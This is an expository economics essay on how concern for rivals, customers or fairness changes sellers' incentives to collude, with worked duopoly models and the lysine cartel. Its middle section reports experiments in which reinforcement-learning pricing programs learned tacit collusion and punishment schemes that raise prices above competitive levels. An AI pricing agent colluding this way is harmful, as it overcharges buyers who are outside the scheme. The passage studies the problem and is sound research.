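# Concern for rivals and concern for total welfare: which social preferences make collusion easier

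## How concern for others enters a pricing game

In economics, a social preference is an objective that depends on others' payoffs as well as one's own. A seller with such a preference may care about its rivals, its customers, or everyone its price affects. Rivals benefit when the seller charges more and customers benefit when it charges less, though people tend to call all of these preferences prosocial. James Randall, president of the American agricultural company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), once told an executive at ADM's largest competitor that his firm had a slogan: "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy."

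The two companies belonged to a cartel, a group of sellers who fix prices together, in the world market for lysine, an animal feed additive. Hammond recounted in *Caught in the Act* (2005), a speech for the US Justice Department, that jurors heard Randall's remark on tape. Johnsen and Kvaløy (2018), in *Conspiracy against the Public*, put the overcharge to lysine buyers at an estimated $140 million. They treat collusion as a kind of cooperation, and it is cooperation in the ordinary sense, because each member gives up a chance to take sales from the others and all the members end up richer, at the expense of people outside the cartel.

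### A market with two sellers

A small example shows how large the gain and the harm are. Two sellers make the same product at a cost of c per unit. Each decides how much to produce, and buyers then take the total output, Q, at a price of a − Q, where a is the price at which nobody buys anything. Let a − c equal 12. The margin, price minus unit cost, is then 12 − Q, and the sellers together earn Q(12 − Q).

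Buyers gain too, since most of them would have paid more than they did. Consumer surplus is the sum of those differences, and with this demand curve it comes to Q²/2. Total welfare is the profits of both sellers plus consumer surplus. (Where production harms outsiders, for instance through pollution, total welfare also subtracts that harm. The example has none.)

| Outcome | Total output | Margin | Total profit | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
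|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| Self-interested quantity competition | 8 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Price at cost | 12 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

The monopoly row shows what a single owner of both firms would choose. The middle row shows the outcome when each seller cares only about its own profit and they meet once. If seller 2 produces q₂, seller 1 earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), and its best choice is q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. The same rule holds for seller 2. Both rules are satisfied only when each seller produces 4. This is the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, meaning that neither seller can gain by changing its output alone. Total output is higher than the monopolist's because a seller who expands also lowers the price of its rival's units, and a self-interested seller ignores that loss.

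The last row would be the equilibrium if sellers of identical goods with identical costs chose prices instead of quantities. Price would then equal marginal cost, as *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) explains. Because the sellers here choose quantities, the benchmark is the middle row. A price is supracompetitive if it is above the equilibrium price for self-interested sellers who meet only once, so in this market any price with a margin above 4 counts.

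Moving from the middle row to the monopoly row gives the sellers 4 more in total and leaves the buyers 14 worse off. This is a gain if the sum includes only the sellers, but a net loss of 10 if it also includes the buyers.

Suppose each seller produces 3, half the monopoly output, and earns 18. If seller 1 expects seller 2 to stay at 3, it maximizes its profit by raising its own output to 4.5. Total output then rises to 7.5 and the margin falls from 6 to 4.5. Seller 1 earns 20.25, a gain of 2.25, while seller 2 earns 13.5, a loss of 4.5. The lower price raises consumer surplus by about 10.1.

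### Whose payoffs count

A simple objective covers most of the cases of interest. Write π₁ and π₂ for the two sellers' profits and CS for consumer surplus. Seller 1 maximises

U₁ = π₁ + λπ₂ + θCS

and seller 2 maximises the mirror image. The number λ is the rival weight: how much a seller values one unit of its rival's profit relative to one unit of its own. At λ = 0.5, a dollar in the rival's account is worth fifty cents in one's own. The number θ is the consumer weight, which does the same job for consumer surplus. Either number can be zero, and λ can be negative if a seller would pay to see its rival do badly.

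The deviation just described is worth 2.25 − 4.5λ + 10.125θ to seller 1 in the round when it happens. The last column of this table gives that value for four objectives.

| Objective | λ | θ | What the seller maximises | Value of breaking ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0 | 0 | Own profit | 2.25 |
| Team reward | 1 | 0 | Both sellers' profits | −2.25 |
| Consumer concern | 0 | above 0 | Own profit plus some weight on consumer surplus | 2.25 + 10.125θ |
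| Total-welfare concern | 1 | 1 | Both sellers' profits plus consumer surplus | 7.875 |

In machine learning, a "team reward" is a training reward equal to the sum or average of the rewards of all agents in a group. Averaging only divides the sum by a constant, so it changes no decision. Developers often use a team reward because they want agents to cooperate. If the group consists of two competing sellers, the team reward is exactly the objective of a monopolist who owns both firms. If the group also includes the buyers, with equal weight, the team reward is total welfare. The outcome therefore depends much more on the reference group, meaning the set of parties whose payoffs the preference counts, than on a general intention to be nice.

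The formula fixes λ and θ in advance, so it cannot describe social preferences in which the weight on a rival's profit varies with circumstances. A seller with inequity aversion, a dislike of earning either less or more than others, weights a rival's profit differently depending on who is ahead. A reciprocal seller raises or lowers the weight according to how the rival has behaved.

### One round and many

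Johnsen and Kvaløy distinguish two motives for cooperating when people meet repeatedly. People may cooperate to satisfy a social preference, or out of self-interest, because a partner who sees cooperation today is more likely to cooperate tomorrow. Both motives can produce the same high price, and they are easy to confuse.

If two sellers with λ = 1 and θ = 0 meet exactly once, each wants total output to be 6. Neither wants to expand, because that would reduce its rival's profit by more than it would raise its own. The margin is 6, the full monopoly margin, so preferences alone produce a supracompetitive price, without any fear of consequences. More generally, a positive rival weight raises the one-shot price and a positive consumer weight lowers it.

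Two self-interested sellers cannot hold the margin at 6 in a single round, because each would gain 2.25 by producing more. If they expect to meet again, they can use what economists call a grim trigger strategy, in which they produce 3 each as long as both have always done so and go back to 4 each forever after any breach. Whether this works depends on how much the sellers care about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a seller puts on profit one round ahead relative to profit today. It is lower if the seller is impatient or if there is a good chance that the market will not open again.

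Sticking to the rule brings 18 in every round, which is worth 18/(1 − δ) in today's terms. Breaking it brings 20.25 once and then 16 in every later round, worth 20.25 + 16δ/(1 − δ). Sticking is at least as good when

δ ≥ (20.25 − 18)/(20.25 − 16) = 9/17, or about 0.53.

This is the critical discount factor, the lowest weight on future payoffs at which collusion can last. It depends on the type of punishment, and 9/17 is the value for grim trigger. It does not depend on setting a − c to 12, and students derive the same 9/17 for a rescaled version of the market in MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.15/6.207 Networks Problem Set #9*. Collusion is easier when the critical value is lower, because less patient sellers can sustain it.

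Economists use "collusion" to mean this second arrangement, in which prices stay above the competitive level because sellers expect a price cut to bring punishment later. The sellers may have agreed on it explicitly or arrived at it tacitly, each working out what the other would do. As Bichler and colleagues note, the folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, implies that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes. Producing 4 each forever is only one of these outcomes, so patience makes collusion possible but not inevitable.

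Social preferences change all three payoffs in the fraction. A seller who cares about its rival gets less satisfaction from cheating, which helps collusion. But two such sellers would also charge a fairly high price after collusion broke down. This makes a breakdown less of a threat, which hurts collusion. Determining which effect is larger requires calculating the payoffs.

The lysine cartel illustrates why friendly talk is weak evidence about preferences. *United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson* (Kanne, 2000), the appeal court's opinion, describes the scheme. In June 1992 three of the producers agreed on a price schedule, and the price soon rose from $0.70 to $1.05 a pound. They had not agreed on how much each would sell, so every member had a reason to undercut the others, and the price fell in the spring of 1993. That October Michael Andreas, ADM's vice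 chairman, threatened to flood the market unless the producers settled on sales volumes. The producers then agreed to quotas and monthly sales reports. A firm that sold more than its share would compensate the others by buying lysine from them. After that, the agreed price held through the first months of 1994.

Johnsen and Kvaløy cite the lysine case as anecdotal support for the idea that a secret conspiracy against customers creates bonds between its members. It may have done so, but sellers with a high rival weight would have had much less need for a threat, an auditor and a compensation scheme. The lysine producers' behavior fits λ = 0 pretty well.

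One way to tell the two sources of a high price apart is to remove the threat of punishment, either by having sellers know that they will never meet again or by making them unable to remember what the other did. Self-interested sellers who understand their situation then go back to a margin of 4, while sellers with λ = 1 stay at 6.

### Collusion among sellers that care only about profit

Software makes this test easy to run, because a researcher can write the seller's objective and then switch off its memory or patience. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Its technology is now mostly of historical interest, but the experiment settled a question of principle. Two pricing programs sold somewhat different products in a simulated market. Each program set its price every period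 and could see both prices from the period before. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of how well each price has done in each situation. Each program's reward was its own profit.

Calvano and colleagues measured the results by profit gain, which is 0 when profit equals the one-shot equilibrium level and 1 when it equals the monopoly level. In the duopoly above, a total profit of 32 would be a gain of 0 and a total profit of 36 a gain of 1. The programs ended up with gains between 0.7 and 0.9.

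High profits alone would not have shown collusion, since programs that have learned badly can also overcharge. So the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival for a single period. The rival cut its own price in response, and prices then rose again, usually returning to their earlier level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut first ended up worse off overall. The researchers also tested what happened when future profits counted for less. With a discount factor of 0.95, the profit gain was above 80%. At 0.35, a little below the roughly 0.40 that grim trigger would require in that market, the gain was 16%, and the coarse grid of available prices could account for about 12 of those 16 points. Programs with no memory also priced close to the one-shot equilibrium.

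So sellers with no concern for others (λ = 0 and θ = 0) can learn to collude without communicating or making an agreement. It is less clear how often this would happen outside a simulation. In a typical configuration, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle down. Bichler and colleagues point to later work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude at all, and they see little evidence that real sellers commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

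*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, version of October 2026) addressed the problem of speed. The market was the same, and each program again pursued only its own profit, but the programs used a newer method, soft actor-critic. It uses neural networks, so it can choose any price in a range and apply what it learns about one price to nearby prices. Each of the 100 runs lasted 50,000 periods, which is still close to six years if a period is an hour. The mean profit gain was about 30%, and individual runs ranged from about 10% to 60%.

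Frick then applied the forced price cut, making each program in turn depart from its learned price for one period. The departure was unprofitable in 36% of these tests (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). But the share was already 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the one-shot equilibrium, presumably because a program that is nearly making its best one-shot choice has little to gain by switching to it. An unprofitable deviation alone therefore doesn't prove collusion. The programs' responses to the cut are stronger evidence. In the runs that passed the test at the end of training, the rival answered with a low price of its own, and the two then raised prices in small matching steps until they were back where they started.

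In the remaining tests cheating was profitable, though typically by only hundredths of a percent. Some of those programs punished too weakly to deter a price cut, and others charged high prices whatever the rival did. Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another common training method, and found profit gains above 80% after about 5,000 periods with no punishment scheme to support them. Those programs had a λ of zero and had not learned that undercutting would be profitable, but an observer who saw only their prices could easily have mistaken them for sellers with a large λ. Attributing an AI seller's high prices to concern for its rivals therefore requires first running the same training on a purely self-interested seller.

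## Weight on rivals' profits

Sellers put positive weight on a rival's profits when they are altruistic towards the rival or share a team reward with it. They effectively do the same when an investor holds a stake in both firms.

Economists have long put such weights into their models. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, note that Francis Edgeworth included concern for others in his 1881 model. In 1973 Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot defined a firm's "coefficient of cooperation" as the weight it puts on its rivals' average profit. Escrihuela-Villar (2015), in *A Note on the Equivalence of the Conjectural Variations Solution*, gives its range, from −1, where the price falls to cost, through 0, where firms behave like ordinary self-interested quantity-setters, to its maximum, where they behave like a monopolist. With two sellers, the coefficient equals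 λ.

Psychologists express this weight as an angle, the social value orientation, which some AI researchers also use to build training rewards. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (Calderone and Oishi, 2024) defines it for two players, where a player with angle φ puts a weight of cos φ on its own result and sin φ on the other's. Dividing both weights by cos φ changes no decision, so λ = tan φ. Self-interest is 0°, a λ of 0.5 is about 27°, and a team reward is 45°. At −45°, λ is −1, and the seller cares only about the gap between its own profit and its rival's.

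### Prices when sellers meet once

In the quantity market from the previous section, seller 1 now maximises

q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂) + λq₂(12 − q₁ − q₂).

Producing slightly more changes its own profit at a rate of 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ per unit. It also lowers the price of everything the rival sells, which costs the rival q₂ per unit, and seller 1 counts a fraction λ of that loss. Output is best where 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ − λq₂ = 0, which gives

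q₁ = [12 − (1 + λ)q₂]/2.

Seller 2 follows the same rule with the roles reversed, and both rules hold when each seller produces 12/(3 + λ). Total output therefore falls from 8 to 6 as λ rises from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.5, total output is 6.86, the margin is 5.14 rather than 4, and consumer surplus is 23.5 rather than 32. Buyers lose 8.5 of the 14 they would lose under a full monopoly, even though the sellers interact only once and make no threats.

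If only seller 1 has a λ of 0.5, it cuts its output to 2.4 and its self-interested rival expands to 4.8. The margin still rises, to 4.8, so buyers pay more, but seller 1's profit falls from 16 to 11.5 while the rival's rises to 23. If seller 1's λ is 1 instead, it produces nothing and the rival becomes a monopolist.

Adding sellers usually protects buyers, but concern for rivals removes much of that protection. If each of n sellers puts weight λ on every other seller's profit, total output is 12n/[n + 1 + λ(n − 1)]. Ten self-interested sellers produce 10.9 in total and earn a margin of 1.1. With λ = 0.5, ten sellers produce 7.7 and earn a margin of 4.3, which is higher than the margin two self-interested sellers would earn. With λ = 1, total output is 6 regardless of the number of sellers.

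At angles above 45°, each seller values a dollar of its rival's profit more than a dollar of its own. At λ = 3, or about 72°, total output in the symmetric equilibrium is 4. The sellers together earn 32, the same as if both were selfish, and consumer surplus falls to 8. Calderone and Oishi find that in some games of this general type the equilibrium can diverge as the angles change.

An observer cannot tell from outputs and prices alone whether a seller cares about its rival. Suppose a seller cares nothing for its rival but believes that every extra unit it makes will lead the rival to make λ extra units, a belief economists call a conjectural variation. The seller's best output now satisfies 12 − q₁ − q₂ − (1 + λ)q₁ = 0, which again gives 12/(3 + λ) in a symmetric equilibrium. Escrihuela-Villar proves that the two models match in any symmetric quantity-setting market and adds that intermediate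 values of the weight may represent imperfect collusion. An estimated λ of 0.5 could therefore reflect concern for the rival, an expectation that the rival will respond, or imperfect collusion.

The one-shot result depends heavily on which variable sellers choose. Suppose they set prices for identical goods, and all buyers choose the cheaper one. If two sellers share a total profit of Π at some price above cost, each values that outcome at (1 + λ)Π/2. By undercutting slightly, a seller takes almost all of Π and leaves the rival with nothing. The seller prefers to undercut whenever λ is below 1, so undercutting continues until price reaches cost. In a single meeting, a seller who values a rival's dollar at 99 cents therefore sets the same price as one who doesn't value it at all.

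Even at λ = 1, when both sellers want to maximize their combined profit, that profit can stay well below the monopoly level here. If both charge a low price and one raises its price alone, its customers switch to the other and the combined profit does not change, so neither has a reason to raise its price alone.

### Collusion when sellers meet repeatedly

Now let the two quantity-setters meet in every round and try to hold output at 3 each under the grim trigger rule. After a breach they return forever to their one-shot equilibrium, which is now 12/(3 + λ) each instead of 4. Each seller values three possible rounds as follows, counting λ times the rival's profit:

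- Sticking to the agreement is worth 18(1 + λ).
- The best breach is an output of 4.5 − 1.5λ, worth 2.25(3 + λ)².
- A round of punishment is worth 144(1 + λ)²/(3 + λ)².

The temptation to cheat is the second value minus the first, which simplifies to 2.25(1 − λ)². The loss from each round of punishment is the first minus the third, or 18(1 + λ)(1 − λ)²/(3 + λ)². Collusion lasts if δ is at least the temptation divided by the sum of the temptation and the loss. The factor (1 − λ)² cancels, leaving a critical discount factor of

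(3 + λ)²/[(3 + λ)² + 8(1 + λ)].

This equals 9/17, or 0.529, for self-interested sellers, as before, and 0.505 at λ = 0.5. The change is small because the effects of the weaker temptation and the milder punishment nearly cancel out. Going from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5 cuts the temptation by 75%, from 2.25 to 0.56, and the loss from punishment by 72%, from 2 to 0.55. Collusion gets slightly easier because the temptation falls by a slightly larger percentage than the loss.

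The critical value approaches 0.5 as λ approaches 1. At exactly λ = 1 there is no temptation left, and patience stops mattering.

The small change in the critical value matters less to buyers than the margin they face when collusion fails. Self-interested sellers then return to a margin of 4, but sellers with λ = 0.5 return only to 5.14, so most of the overcharge remains.

Price competition with identical goods gives a very different result. The monopoly profit is 36, and each seller values an equal split at 18(1 + λ). A seller who cheats captures almost all 36, so the temptation is 18(1 − λ). Goodwill does not soften the punishment, because the price still falls to cost for any λ below 1. Neither seller then earns a profit, so the loss is the full 18(1 + λ). The critical discount factor is therefore (1 − λ)/2. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 halves the temptation from 18 to 9, while it raises the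 loss from 18 to 27 because the seller also cares about the rival's lost profit.

Most real products differ somewhat, so a buyer doesn't switch for a penny. In a simple case between the two extremes, each seller chooses its margin, and a rise in the rival's margin adds half as much to a seller's sales as an equal rise in its own margin takes away. Self-interested sellers in this market earn two-thirds of the monopoly margin when they meet once, as in the quantity market, and their critical discount factor is again 9/17. When sellers put weight λ on the rival's profit, the critical discount factor follows the quantity market's formula with 3 − λ in place of 3 + λ. The table compares the three markets.

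| Rival weight λ | One-shot margin, quantity-setting | Critical discount factor, quantity-setting | Critical discount factor, price-setting, identical goods | Critical discount factor, price-setting, differing goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.40 | 0.610 | 0.750 | 0.754 |
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.529 | 0.500 | 0.529 |
| 0.25 | 4.62 | 0.514 | 0.375 | 0.431 |
| 0.5 | 5.14 | 0.505 | 0.250 | 0.342 |
| 0.75 | 5.60 | 0.501 | 0.125 | 0.266 |

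The last column starts at the same value as the quantity market's column but falls much faster as λ rises. At λ = 0.5 the temptation to deviate is down by 75% in both markets, but the loss from punishment is down by only 46% when sellers set prices for differentiated goods. Their one-shot margin rises to 80% of the monopoly level, against 86% in the quantity market, so they lose more if collusion breaks down. In all three markets, a higher weight on rivals' profits makes collusion easier.

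### Managers whose pay depends on beating a rival

Many companies pay executives for relative performance, so a manager's pay rises with the firm's own profit and falls with its competitors' profits. This corresponds to a negative λ. *Managerial Collusive Behavior under Asymmetric Incentive Schemes* (Guigou and de Lamirande, 2015) cites a survey of 494 large American firms, 34% of which tied managers' pay to relative performance. On average, those firms tied 49% of the value of performance-based pay to it.

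Guigou and de Lamirande analyse the same linear quantity duopoly with the same punishment. When both managers have equal weights, their formula reduces to the one above. The critical discount factor is 0.571 at λ = −1/3 and approaches 1 as λ approaches −1, where collusion becomes impossible in practice. A negative weight therefore raises the critical discount factor much more than a positive weight of the same size lowers it.

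Spite hinders collusion less when it is uneven. If both managers have a λ of −1/3, the critical discount factor is 0.571. If one has −2/3 and the other has 0, the average is the same but it falls to about 0.558. This assumes that the managers split the market so that both are equally tempted to cheat, which here gives the more aggressive manager five-eighths of it. Guigou and de Lamirande conclude that relative pay, contrary to its reputation, can support collusion if a rise in the weights comes with a large enough gap between them.

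Toshihiro Matsumura and Noriaki Matsushima had reached the symmetric result in *Competitiveness and Stability of Collusive Behavior* (2012), finding that a stronger relative-performance motive destabilises collusion. They contrast this with the standard result that collusion is more stable when firms set prices than when they set quantities, even though price-setting is usually the fiercer form of competition. The second row of the table has the same ordering, with 0.500 for price-setting and 0.529 for quantity-setting.

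*Collusive Stability with Relative Performance and Network Externalities* (2024) claims an exception for products, such as telephones, that buyers value more when other people have them too. It reports that when this network effect is strong enough, a competitive motive makes collusion more stable, which would mean that goodwill makes it less stable. But the paper's formula for each seller's output after collusion breaks down turns negative at exactly the threshold where this reversal begins, and sellers cannot produce a negative amount. Below that threshold, the paper's result matches Matsumura and Matsushima's.

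### When goodwill weakens the threat too much

In the quantity market, goodwill helped collusion only narrowly, by 75% against 72%. It could easily hinder collusion in other games, and in some it does. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argued that altruists have difficulty enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals.

Alger and Weibull rework Bernheim and Stark's main example. Two people each own one unit of a good and decide how much of it to keep, up to 99%, with the rest going to the other person. Each needs some of both goods, so satisfaction depends on the product of what a person keeps and what the other gives. Cooperation means that both keep half. If a selfish pair falls out, both keep 99%, and satisfaction drops by about 55%. Now give each person a weight of 1/9 on the other's satisfaction. After falling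 out they still pass on a tenth of their goods, and because that first tenth is worth a great deal to someone who has almost none, satisfaction drops by only about 23%. The temptation to cheat shrinks too, but by less. The critical discount factor goes up from about 0.25 to about 0.33. (Alger and Weibull put the rise at 40%, but their formula gives about a third.)

Nakao (2008), in *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, shows that, in general, altruism makes cooperation harder if it shrinks the loss from punishment by a larger percentage than it shrinks the temptation to cheat. In his model two people give each other gifts, and giving an amount *a* costs the giver *a* raised to some power. If the cost is *a*², more altruism always makes cooperation easier. If it is *a*⁴, small gifts cost almost nothing, so even slightly altruistic people keep giving after an agreement collapses, which leaves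 little punishment to deter cheating. Cooperation is then hardest for people who are moderately altruistic. The critical discount factor for the best possible level of giving is 0.25 with no altruism, peaks at around 0.37 when λ is about 0.25, and then declines a little.

By Nakao's test, altruism makes collusion slightly easier in the quantity duopoly, because raising λ from 0 to 0.01 lowers the temptation by about 2% and the loss by only about 1.7%. In other markets, the result depends on how much a small increase in λ raises profit after a breakdown. It raises profit sharply in the sharing game but not at all under price competition with identical goods.

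Some empirical evidence supports the softening effect. Nakao cites two studies of group lending, in which borrowers are liable for each other's debts. One covers nineteenth-century Ireland and Germany, and the other covers modern Thailand. In both, lending was less successful where borrowers had closer ties. This evidence is suggestive at best, because close neighbours may also have bad harvests in the same year, which could explain the same pattern.

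Goodwill can weaken a threat by softening the punishment, but Povey (2011), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, also distinguishes a willingness effect, in which altruists are less ready to punish at all. The duopoly calculations leave this effect out by assuming a return to the one-shot equilibrium, which each seller would choose anyway once trust has gone. A cartel that relies on a harsher punishment, such as Michael Andreas's threat to flood the lysine market, needs members who would carry it out, and a high weight on rivals' profits makes that harder to believe. In Povey's 2012 version, which uses the best available punishments, high levels of altruism destroy an efficient equilibrium.

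Alger and Weibull give an example of unwillingness to punish in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 10 and the other player earns nothing. Players who put a weight above 2/3 on the other's payoff cooperate without any threat. Players with a weight of 1/4 or less can credibly threaten to respond to a defection by defecting forever, a strategy called grim trigger. Between these weights, grim trigger fails at every discount factor, because defecting against a defector raises a player's own payoff by 2 but lowers the other's by 8, and a player with a weight above 1/4 won't make that trade.

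That failure depends largely on the choice of punishment, however, because an altruist who cannot carry out one threat may still have others. If players with a weight of 1/2 catch one of them cheating, they could switch permanently to a pattern in which the cheater cooperates and the victim defects. Neither would want to deviate from this pattern alone, and the cheater does badly under it. With this threat, cooperation survives at any discount factor of 0.2 or more. Alger and Weibull state that they consider only grim trigger.

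A laboratory experiment suggests that concern for the other player matters most when cooperation is not an equilibrium. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand measured altruism with a dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a passive stranger, and then had the same people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with random noise. Generous givers cooperated more when the game had no cooperative equilibrium, but giving did not predict cooperation when the game had one. The participants were playing an abstract game rather than selling in a market, but the pattern pretty well fits the quantity duopoly, where λ has a large effect on the one-shot price and hardly any on whether patient sellers can collude.

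### Sellers who ask what would happen if both did the same

A seller may also hold back for a reason that involves no affection for its rival. Alger and Weibull model people who partly ask what would happen to them if everyone acted as they do, an idea close to Kant's test for moral rules. In earlier work they found that natural selection particularly favours preferences of this kind, and other researchers have since trained language models on them. Write κ for the weight on that question. A seller in the quantity market then maximises

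(1 − κ)q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂) + κq₁(12 − 2q₁).

The first part is its actual profit, and the second is the profit it would make if its rival copied its output. With both sellers alike, setting the effect of a small change in q₁ to zero gives 12 − 3q − κq = 0, so each seller produces 12/(3 + κ), the same as it would with an equal weight on its rival's profit. Alger and Weibull show that wherever payoffs change smoothly with each player's choice, the same first-order condition holds for altruists and Kantians of equal weight in any symmetric equilibrium that is not at the edge of the possible choices.

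The match also holds in the repeated quantity market. The temptation for a Kantian seller is 2.25(1 − κ)²/(1 + κ) and the loss is 18(1 − κ)²/(3 + κ)². Both are the altruist's figures divided by 1 + κ, so the critical discount factor is the same. But in the sharing game, Alger and Weibull find that cooperation is somewhat harder for Kantians than for altruists, and harder for altruists than for egoists.

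Whether a seller feels sympathy for a competitor or follows a moral principle makes no difference to customers. The Kantian seller asks what would happen if all *sellers* did as it does, and leaves buyers out of the question. At κ = 1, both sellers sincerely follow a rule they would want the other to follow, and they charge the monopoly price.

Altruism and Kantian morality lead to different prices when sellers offer identical goods, because a tiny price cut then makes a seller's sales jump. Two altruists with a λ below 1 end up pricing at cost, but this is not an equilibrium for Kantian sellers at any κ above zero. A Kantian seller who alone raises its price from cost to the monopoly price loses its sales but no profit, and it gains κ times the 18 it would earn if its rival did the same. Similarly, Alger and Weibull find that when players must coordinate on one of two norms, altruists can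 stay stuck in the worse one however much they care about each other, while sufficiently Kantian players leave it.

A Kantian seller with κ below 1 still gains by undercutting a high price, so the two sellers don't settle on a single price. They do avoid the lowest prices, though. With κ = 0.5, a seller would rather charge the monopoly price than accept a margin below about 1.1, whatever its rival charges.

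## Fairness and reciprocity among sellers

Most people's concern for others is less constant than a fixed weight on a rival's profit implies. With inequity aversion, the weight depends on who is richer, and with reciprocity, it depends on how the rival has behaved.

### Disliking unequal profits

The standard formula for inequity aversion comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. For seller 1 in a market with two sellers it is

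U₁ = π₁ − α × max(π₂ − π₁, 0) − β × max(π₁ − π₂, 0).

A seller's utility falls by α for each dollar it trails its rival, or by β for each dollar it leads. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, because people usually mind being behind more than being ahead, and that β is at least 0 and below 1. At β = 0.5, a person who is ahead doesn't care whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other person. At β = 1, they would throw a dollar away just to narrow the gap, which seems implausible. α has no upper limit. A person with α = 4 who is behind would pay a dollar to make the other person lose $1.25.

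Under this formula, the rival weight λ depends on whether the seller is ahead or behind, instead of staying constant. A seller who is ahead maximises (1 − β)π₁ + βπ₂, so its λ is β/(1 − β). A seller who is behind maximises (1 + α)π₁ − απ₂, so its λ is −α/(1 + α). With α = β = 0.5, λ is 1 when the seller is ahead, so it maximises joint profit. When it is behind, λ is −1/3, so it will give up some of its own profit to reduce its rival's by more than three times as much.

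In the quantity market, this switch produces a whole range of one-shot equilibria. Suppose both sellers produce q. They have the same costs and face the same price, so whoever produces more earns more. If one seller expands slightly, its own profit changes at a rate of 12 − 3q per unit and its rival loses q per unit. The seller is now ahead, so it gains only if (1 − β)(12 − 3q) is greater than βq. If it cuts output slightly instead, its own profit changes at a rate of 3q − 12 and its rival gains q. It is now behind, so it gains only if (1 + α)(3q − 12) is greater than αq. Neither seller wants to move if q lies anywhere between

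12(1 − β)/(3 − 2β) and 12(1 + α)/(3 + 2α).

| α | β | Output per seller | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.6 to 4.29 | 3.43 to 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 to 4.5 | 3 to 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 to 4.8 | 2.4 to 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 to 5.45 | 1.09 to 6 |

With α = β = 0.5, the range runs from the monopoly outcome to one more competitive than self-interest would produce. At 3 units each, a seller that expands gains exactly what its rival loses, and it values both amounts equally, so it has no reason to expand. At 4.5 units each, both sellers would earn more if they both cut back. But a seller that cuts back alone gains 1.5 per unit while its rival gains 4.5, and its dislike of the widening gap exactly cancels its gain.

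β sets the highest price the sellers can sustain and α the lowest, but the preference doesn't determine where in that range they end up. As long as β is no more than 0.5, they earn most at the highest price, so sellers who can talk to each other have an obvious reason to choose it.

Santos-Pinto (2007), in *Reciprocity, Inequity Aversion, and Oligopolistic Competition*, derives this range for quantity-setting markets in general. The range arises because inequity-averse sellers imitate each other. A self-interested seller produces less when it expects its rival to produce more, but a seller with α = β = 0.5 matches any rival output between 3 and 4.5. Outside those limits, it still stays closer to its rival's output than a self-interested seller would. If the rival produces 2, it produces 4, while a self-interested seller would produce 5. If the rival produces 6, it produces 4 rather than 3.

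The range also depends on the penalties starting at full strength with the first dollar of inequality. If sellers hardly minded small gaps, for example because the penalty grew with the square of the gap, the only equilibrium with equal outputs would be 4 each. Santos-Pinto proves a general version of this. He also presents a smooth preference that raises output, but in that formula a manager is more satisfied when the firm is ahead, so it really describes a taste for winning.

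When sellers set prices for identical goods, inequity aversion rarely matters. With two sellers, one who undercuts takes the whole profit Π but values it at (1 − β)Π, where β measures how much the seller dislikes earning more than a rival. Sharing is worth Π/2, so a seller prefers to undercut whenever β is below 0.5. Santos-Pinto finds that with n sellers, each needs a β of at least 1 − 1/n to keep the price above cost, which is 0.9 for ten sellers.

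### Why two sellers collude and four usually don't

In laboratory Cournot markets, where participants act as firms and choose how much to produce, they sometimes produce less than the one-shot equilibrium and sometimes more. İriş and Santos-Pinto (2012), in *Experimental Cournot Oligopoly and Inequity Aversion*, argue that inequity aversion can explain both results. They also use it to explain a pattern that Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler reported in 2004. Pairs of sellers sometimes colluded, groups of three came close to the one-shot equilibrium, and groups of four or more never colluded.

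İriş and Santos-Pinto's explanation is that the least fair-minded seller determines the outcome. Outputs have to be equal in these equilibria, and each seller will restrict its output only as far as its own β allows. The seller with the lowest β therefore sets the highest possible price, and the one with the lowest α sets the lowest possible price. If even one seller is self-interested, the only possible outcome is the one that would occur if all were. İriş and Santos-Pinto suppose that each seller's α and β fall at random between 0 and 1. The lower of two βs then averages 1/3, which in the market with a − c = 12 allows a margin of up to 5.1, more than halfway from the margin of 4 for two self-interested sellers to the monopoly margin of 6. The lowest of four βs averages 1/5, which allows a margin of at most 2.9, compared with 2.4 for four self-interested sellers.

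This account isn't a demanding test of the theory. If two sellers may end up anywhere from monopoly to fierce competition, hardly any duopoly result could contradict the prediction. Self-interested sellers who meet repeatedly would show the same effect of numbers, since their critical discount factor rises from 0.53 with two sellers to 0.61 with four. Charles Holt's 1985 experiment supports repetition as the explanation. As İriş and Santos-Pinto note, Holt found collusion only when the same people stayed together throughout. When he matched people at random, the one-shot equilibrium predicted their choices well. Inequity aversion also permits high prices between strangers, so at least some of those pairs should have reached them.

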